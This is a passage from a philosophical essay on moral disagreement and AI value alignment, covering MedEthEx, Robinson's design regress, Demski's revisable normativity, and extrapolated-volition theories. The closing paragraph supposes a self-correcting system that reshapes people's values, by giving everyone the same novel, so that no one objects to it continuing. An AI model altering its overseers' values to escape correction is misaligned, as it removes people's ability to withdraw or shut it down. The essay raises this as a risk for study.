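In practice, designers have mostly used smaller panels. An early system called MedEthEx had a panel of one, a medical ethicist who trained it on cases such as a patient refusing treatment. She rated how strongly each possible response bore on four duties: respecting autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and being just. She then said which response was right. The program looked for a rule that explained all her judgements and used it to predict her advice in new cases. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (2025) points out that MedEthEx couldn't learn from two trainers who disagreed. At best it could approximate one ethicist's judgement, and ethicists disagree about cases, principles and entire theories.

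The designers could add a second ethicist, but they would then need a method for combining the two ethicists' judgements, and they might disagree about that too. Robinson (2025), in *The AI-design regress*, argues that this kind of disagreement leads to a regress. She starts from the requirement that designers avoid arbitrary choices when people disagree about which moral decisions a system should make and which methods would produce them.

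Suppose two designers are building a system to allocate intensive-care beds. One would give the last bed to the youngest patient, the other to whoever arrived first. They could avoid imposing either opinion by surveying the public or by asking a committee of ethicists. But if they disagree about which to do, choosing the survey looks as arbitrary as choosing the youngest patient. They then need a way to choose between the survey and the committee, and they may disagree about that as well.

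Robinson compares the problem to the regress of doubts about how to act under moral uncertainty. She argues that existing strategies for dealing with that regress either have designers stop at too arbitrary a point or are too difficult to implement. She recommends a new strategy made for designers instead.

The existing strategies could run into trouble here. Under Tarsney's single norm, people should act on their beliefs about their reasons, so two designers with different beliefs could both follow it and build different systems. Trammell's endless series works only if every rule measures the options on the same scale, and the designers may disagree about the scale.

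People who disagree about a moral question may also disagree about what kind of answer they want. The conference poster *Moral Disagreement and Artificial Intelligence* contrasts political solutions, which aim at a fair compromise, with epistemic ones, which aim at the truth. Two people who want to see different films usually need a compromise, but if they disagree about when a film starts, they should look it up. Moral disagreement might call for either approach. Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, argues that the choice is best framed in terms of moral risk. A compromise may be unjust, and an attempt to find the truth may impose one side's error on everybody. But to compare these risks, the AI system's designers have to judge how bad each result would be, which may be part of what people disagree about.

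Arbitrariness is less of a problem for a hospital than for a theory of value. If both designers would prefer either the survey or the committee to no system, they could toss a coin, watch how the chosen system performs and change it next year, though the toss wouldn't strengthen the youngest patient's claim to the bed.

### Teaching a system to revise its lessons

Abram Demski (2020), in *Normativity*, proposes that an AI should learn from people what they value, how to reason about those values, how to judge that reasoning, and so on for every further level. Each lesson would be open to revision. A teacher might tell the system to trust what people say when they are calm, and later tell it that it has been giving those statements too much weight.

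Demski thinks that descriptive questions about people must ultimately be settled by facts, such as facts about their brains or about which arguments they accept. He denies that there is any such ground truth for what they *should* value. He thinks there is only a process through which people can revise any view, including their view of what makes a process legitimate. He claims only that we are uncertain at every level and have to manage the uncertainty, and he distinguishes this from the old regress of justification. He agrees with a commenter who compares people to a boat that its crew rebuild at sea, but he wants to spell out the levels because the comparison doesn't show how the crew could improve the boat faster without making it worse.

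Another commenter, Bunthut, objected that any such system needs fixed assumptions to run, so it can't revise everything. If it could, only physics would constrain it. In reply, Demski compared it to a programmable computer, which has fixed hardware but can run almost any program. He wants a system with more built-in structure than a bare computer but without a permanent commitment to one way of choosing between hypotheses.

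This accepts a stopping point and makes it as undemanding as possible, but undemanding assumptions don't favour one panel over another. P's altruists and Q's egoists could both run on the same hardware. If the system ends up with one of them, it is probably because its teachers gave it that sort of feedback, so the teachers' actual attitudes mostly determine the outcome.

The teachers can't give feedback at infinitely many levels. Demski would let them stop once the system has learned enough general lessons to produce, at new levels, roughly the feedback they would have given. Its uncertainty would then be close enough to theirs. He concedes that what counts as close depends on what it means for people to have a particular philosophical taste, and that defining that would already give us the definition we lacked. Engineers can still try the system on difficult cases and check whether its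 uncertainty resembles their own. But someone who wanted the match to determine what is valuable would still need that definition.

### Deferring to a process and defining value by it

*Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, distinguishes coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal about what to build an AI to do, from extrapolated volition, a theory of what people mean by "right". On this theory, asking what is right means asking what we would decide if we knew more, understood ourselves better or had time to consider more arguments. The extra arguments count only if they aren't, in the entry's words, "hacking my brain".

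That condition restates the altruist's problem, since she wants to know whether the novel would hack hers. If the theory defines "right", what counts as hacking can't depend on which conclusion is right, because nothing is right or wrong until that is settled. Someone who only wants advice can treat hacking as a risk. She can keep the novel away from her advisers, or consult some who have read it and some who haven't, and follow them only where they agree. She may miss some good advice this way, but the word "good" still has a meaning.

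Christiano made the same distinction in his comment. He called an idealized self's judgement a useful guide to what is good, but agreed with Carlsmith that it doesn't really work as a definition. In *Indirect decision theory* he had also not yet ruled out delegating questions about how to make decisions to an AI. Yudkowsky's view is harder to classify. He says he can only take the reply he would give after extrapolation and "call it the right answer". But he adds that we can't ask our volitions for an answer if asking them is the only method we know. The extrapolated people have to think about the question itself, as Carlsmith's copies did, and he expects they will have to settle much of it by making a decision.

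We still need a standard to defer to a process, because we have to expect it to do better than we would. A realist can hope that it will come closer to the truth. An anti-realist has to judge it by what she values now, and her values may conflict. But a solar system full of smiley faces is probably bad by all of them, and she can use them to rule out many processes without ranking the rest. She doesn't need the best possible panel, just as a patient with a suspicious mole doesn't need the best possible doctor.

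People already rely on AI systems in this way, though no one has settled what good moral judgement is. Anthropic has published a constitution describing how its AI system Claude should behave. A commentary from the Prindle Institute interprets the document as a bet that it is worth acting as if Claude can judge and reason, whether or not it really can, because it can often produce the right kinds of moral answers. The commentary finds the bet reasonable but warns against assuming that such systems are virtuous. People who call Claude's answers right are judging them by standards they already have. They don't need to define value by what Claude would say, and they can rely on Claude less if its answers get worse.

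Deferring to a process is much riskier if nobody can withdraw from it later. Yudkowsky's system would replace itself or shut down if the extrapolated people didn't want it, but it learns what they want by extrapolating them. If its first version gave everyone the altruist's novel to read, the resulting egoists might have no complaint and the system would carry on, so the altruist would have to object before anyone switched it on.
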